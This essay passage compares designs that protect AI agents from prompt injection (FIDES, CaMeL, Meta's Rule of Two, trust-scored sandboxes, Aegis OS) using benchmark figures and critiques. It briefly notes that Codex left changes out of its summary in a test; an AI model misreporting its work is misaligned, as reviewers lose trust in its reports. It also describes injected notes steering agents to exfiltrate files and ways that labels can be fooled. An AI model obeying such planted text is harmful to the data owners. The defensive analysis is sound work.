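AgentKernel is a design with little evidence behind it so far, and Zou and colleagues write that they have yet to measure its speed and security under realistic conditions. It also gives more initial trust to messages from agents with verified identities, which could be a mistake. A verified identity shows which agent sent a summary, but that agent may have been summarizing emails written by customers.

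Costa and colleagues built and tested a system, FIDES, that also hides some content from the model:

1. FIDES labels each field that a tool returns.
2. If a field is less trusted than the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name.
3. The model can pass that variable to another tool without reading it.
4. If the task depends on what the field contains, a separate model with no tools reads it. The main model can restrict the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no.
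5. Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against a policy.

One policy allows an important action only if trusted content led to it. Another allows data to be sent only to people who have permission to read it. A yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted content is too short to contain an instruction, but whoever supplied the content can still influence the answer.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either.

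The benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, and the researchers reached zero by rejecting all three after reading them. Across the systems they tested, the rejected results included attacks that changed an answer's wording without causing a forbidden action, much as a false exchange rate changes a chart. The researchers also labeled as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks used. The result therefore shows what the checks can do with correct labels, but it doesn't measure how often an operator would label everything correctly.

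The next table gives the share of tasks each system completed when nobody was attacking it.

| System | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged equally over the four settings, adding checks to the ordinary agent cut its completion rate from 84% to 42%. Hiding untrusted fields raised it to 50%. Costa and colleagues emphasize this gain of 8 percentage points, but an operator who currently has no checks would care more about the drop from 84% to 50%.

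Part of that loss comes from GPT-4o's trouble with variables. With o1, a better reasoning model of the time, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent grew to 16 points, and newer models would probably do better. But a better model wouldn't fix some of the failures, because the policy is meant to cause them. Many of the banking tasks involved reading a file and following its instructions, which the policy forbids.

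In FIDES, a tool's result inherits the labels of everything the tool may have read. FIDES used fixed tool calls, and this rule becomes stricter when the tool runs code, because a code interpreter can usually read every file in its sandbox. Its output should therefore get the label of the least trusted file there. Giving the interpreter one workbook instead of a shared folder prevents unrelated files from lowering that label and limits the data that malicious code could steal.

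### Writing the program before reading the data

In CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, the model commits to a program before any untrusted text can influence it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the design, describes how it works:

1. A planning model reads only the user's trusted request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls itself.
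3. When the program needs information from an untrusted text, it calls a reading model, which has no tools and can only return values.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and its permitted readers, and checks these tags before every tool call.

For the price workbook, the planned program would open the file, find the price and category columns, calculate the averages and draw the chart. A note with instructions to upload the rival's quotation can't add that step, because the program is already written. The supplier's sheet about file formats can't add code either.

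This is awkward in the chart task because the program has to refer to columns whose names the planning model hasn't read. The reading model might instead return the position of the price column as a number. A misleading heading could make it choose the wrong column, which would spoil the chart but wouldn't send anything to the supplier. The repair loop is harder to keep, because returning the error from row 317 to the planning model would also pass on the supplier's words. The software could pass on only a fixed code meaning "price is not a number", which is safer but gives the model less help.

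*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance, but doesn't give the figures. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that even restricted Python has features, such as error handling that redirects a program, that make it hard to prove where information can flow. It recommends a simpler language designed for the purpose.

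*Operationalizing CaMeL* also presents CaMeL as an addition to a sandbox. A steered program can email a secret if the sandbox allows email, but CaMeL can check where the contents came from before the message is sent. The sandbox is still necessary for code that reads files and contacts addresses without going through the interpreter.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a check that a developer can make while designing a product. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

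- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should have human approval or another reliable check on its actions. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but it covers more than data theft because property C includes changes such as deleting a record.

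In one of Meta's examples, a research assistant with properties A and C browses the web in a sandbox without the user's logins. An internal coding agent with B and C can change production systems, but it may read only material whose authors pass a check. People can review material that the check wrongly excludes. An agent can also change which properties it has partway through a session, for example by browsing first and then permanently turning off outside communication before it opens private files.

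Meta goes too far in claiming that an injection "will result in no meaningful impact" when the agent has no sensitive access. A steered program with a network connection could still attack someone else's website or run up a bill, which is why the web-page row above includes a limit on requests. The rule also treats trust as yes or no, so a supplier with a contract counts the same as an anonymous commenter. Meta reports no tests. It acknowledges that users may approve actions without reading them and that the rule doesn't cover false information in an answer.

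### Scoring the agent instead of the input

Huang, Mehmood and colleagues (2025), in *Fortifying the Agentic Web*, also propose a sandbox that adjusts automatically, but they base it on the agent's record. They combine measures of its recent behavior, reputation, past performance and compliance into a trust score *T*. The strictness of the sandbox is then

*C*max × (1 − *T*) + *C*min

where *C*max and *C*min are supposed to be the maximum and minimum levels. With a score from 0 to 1, a fully trusted agent gets *C*min, as intended. An agent with no trust gets *C*max + *C*min, which is above the stated maximum unless the minimum is zero. If the levels run from 1 to 5, the formula gives 6. The correction is simple:

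*C*min + (*C*max − *C*min) × (1 − *T*)

The corrected formula would still be a poor defense against planted text. Huang and colleagues calculate recent behavior by averaging how closely an agent's actions match expected ones. Suppose the average covers the last 100 actions. The first 99 scored a perfect 1, and the last, an upload of the rival's quotation, scored 0. The average is 0.99, so the sandbox barely tightens, and only after the agent has uploaded the quotation. A sandbox set according to the trust level of the input would have been strict before the model wrote any code.

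An agent's record is more useful for detecting declining performance or tampering with the agent itself. Huang and colleagues also suggest running each risky task in a temporary environment that the software destroys afterward, which is worth doing whatever other limits the operator sets.

### Labels that spread and labels that are wrong

A common objection to taint labels is that they eventually make everything untrusted. Zou and colleagues illustrate this with a session that contains a user's preference, a private email and a public web excerpt. If the whole session gets one label, everything in it is marked "untrusted and secret", even the preference. The drop in the ordinary agent's completion rate on AgentDojo shows how much this can hurt performance.

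AgentKernel labels each remembered item according to the passages that support it, so the preference stays trusted after the agent reads the web page. This depends on correctly identifying where each passage begins and ends, and Zou and colleagues accept that an attacker could blur those boundaries. In Choi and colleagues' attacks, planted text imitated a separate record from a trusted person, which shows how this could happen.

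It therefore makes sense to use detailed labels when deciding what an agent may remember, and one label for the whole context when deciding what its code may do, because a mistake about a remembered preference is usually easier to correct than an upload. The operator can reduce unnecessary restrictions on the code by starting a new session for each task and hiding text that the model doesn't need to read.

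Labels can also be wrong from the start. Stolen passwords, imported spreadsheet tabs and error reports from strangers can all put an outsider's words in a system the operator trusts. If someone had labeled Sentry's reports as trusted, FIDES would have enforced its policy correctly and still allowed the command in the fake report. Meta's check on authors has the same weakness.

Careful labeling won't catch every such case, so the sandbox settings for trusted inputs should be strict enough that one wrong label isn't a disaster. This is why even the bottom row of the table requires short-lived tokens and approval before a payment.

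### Tasks that need both the web and private data

Suppose the analyst wants to compare the company's confidential purchase history with prices that competitors publish online. The agent can first collect the public prices in a sandbox with no private files. It then permanently loses network access before opening the purchase history. A hostile page may still distort the comparison, but the agent has no way to send the history to the page's author.

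This works less well if the search depends on the private data. A search for only the products the company buys would reveal its purchase list. The agent could avoid this by downloading prices for a whole category and discarding the ones it doesn't need, though that takes longer. Alternatively, the analyst could approve the list of search terms once.

Some tasks alternate between private data and untrusted text too often to be split cleanly. A coding agent may read a private program, look up an error message, try a suggested repair and then look up the next error. A separate research model could search without access to the program, but each question may reveal something about the code, and each answer may contain a planted fragment. An agent that reads incoming email and replies from private records is even harder to secure, because every message requires all three of Meta's properties.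 The operator can restrict whom it may write to or require approval for each new recipient. If neither is acceptable, the operator is taking a risk that the sandbox can't remove.

### The case for one strict default

The simplest alternative is to treat every input as untrusted and run all code under the same strict sandbox settings. There is a strong case for this, since most inputs are untrusted anyway and a graded system would usually apply its strict settings. Nobody has to maintain trust labels, and an attacker can't get a looser sandbox by placing text in a trusted system. The operator can also test one configuration much more thoroughly than eight.

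Zhao (2026), in *Aegis OS*, shows how a uniform posture can be strict without constantly interrupting the user:

1. The software makes a private copy of the project for the agent.
2. The agent edits the copy and runs code in a sandbox without asking for permission.
3. A proxy limits its network requests and adds access keys only to requests that match a rule, so the agent never has the keys themselves.
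4. When the agent finishes, the user approves the changes before the software merges them into the real project.

In records of 52 real coding sessions, asking about every change would have interrupted the user on 53.3% of the agent's tool calls. An allowlist of routine commands would have reduced this to 28.5%, and Aegis OS would have reduced it to 1.1%. Aegis OS also stopped all 80 attacks in Zhao's tests, every one of which succeeded without it.

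Zhao designed both the system and the attacks, so independent tests might find gaps. The protection also depends on the agent doing all its work through Aegis OS, with its ordinary tools turned off or intercepted. A single approval at the end helps only if the user reads the changes, including any the agent left out of its summary, as Codex did in NVIDIA's test.

A strict default restricts every user, including those who don't need the protection. Davidovich and colleagues measured lower success rates under strict policies, and these would affect even a developer working only with her own files. Zhao notes that developers often turn off protections to avoid interruptions. If they would disable a strict policy but leave a graded one on, the graded policy could easily protect them better.

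The best compromise is probably to start every task in the strict posture and loosen it only when the operator can identify the authors of every input or has removed everything sensitive from reach. An unlabeled file then leaves the sandbox strict, so forgetting a label costs convenience instead of data. The other designs can make up for some of what the strict posture takes away:

| Task | Suitable approach | Main cost |
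|---|---|---|
| Charts and calculations from uploaded files | One strict default with no network | The user has to supply any outside data |
| Web research followed by private analysis | Separate stages, with the web first | Searches can't depend on private data |
| Office assistant with fixed tools | Labels and hidden variables | Many tasks fail when they depend on untrusted text |
| Regular imports in a known format | A program written before the data arrives | Unexpected formats need a person |
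| Coding on projects with mixed authors | A private copy with approval at the end, and stricter limits for outside material | Someone has to review the changes |

A company that only draws charts from suppliers' workbooks has no reason to build a labeling system. The charts don't need a network, so the strict setting has almost no drawbacks. Labels are more likely to be worth the effort when the same agent also updates the purchasing database, because the agent then needs database permissions that the company wouldn't want a supplier's workbook to influence.
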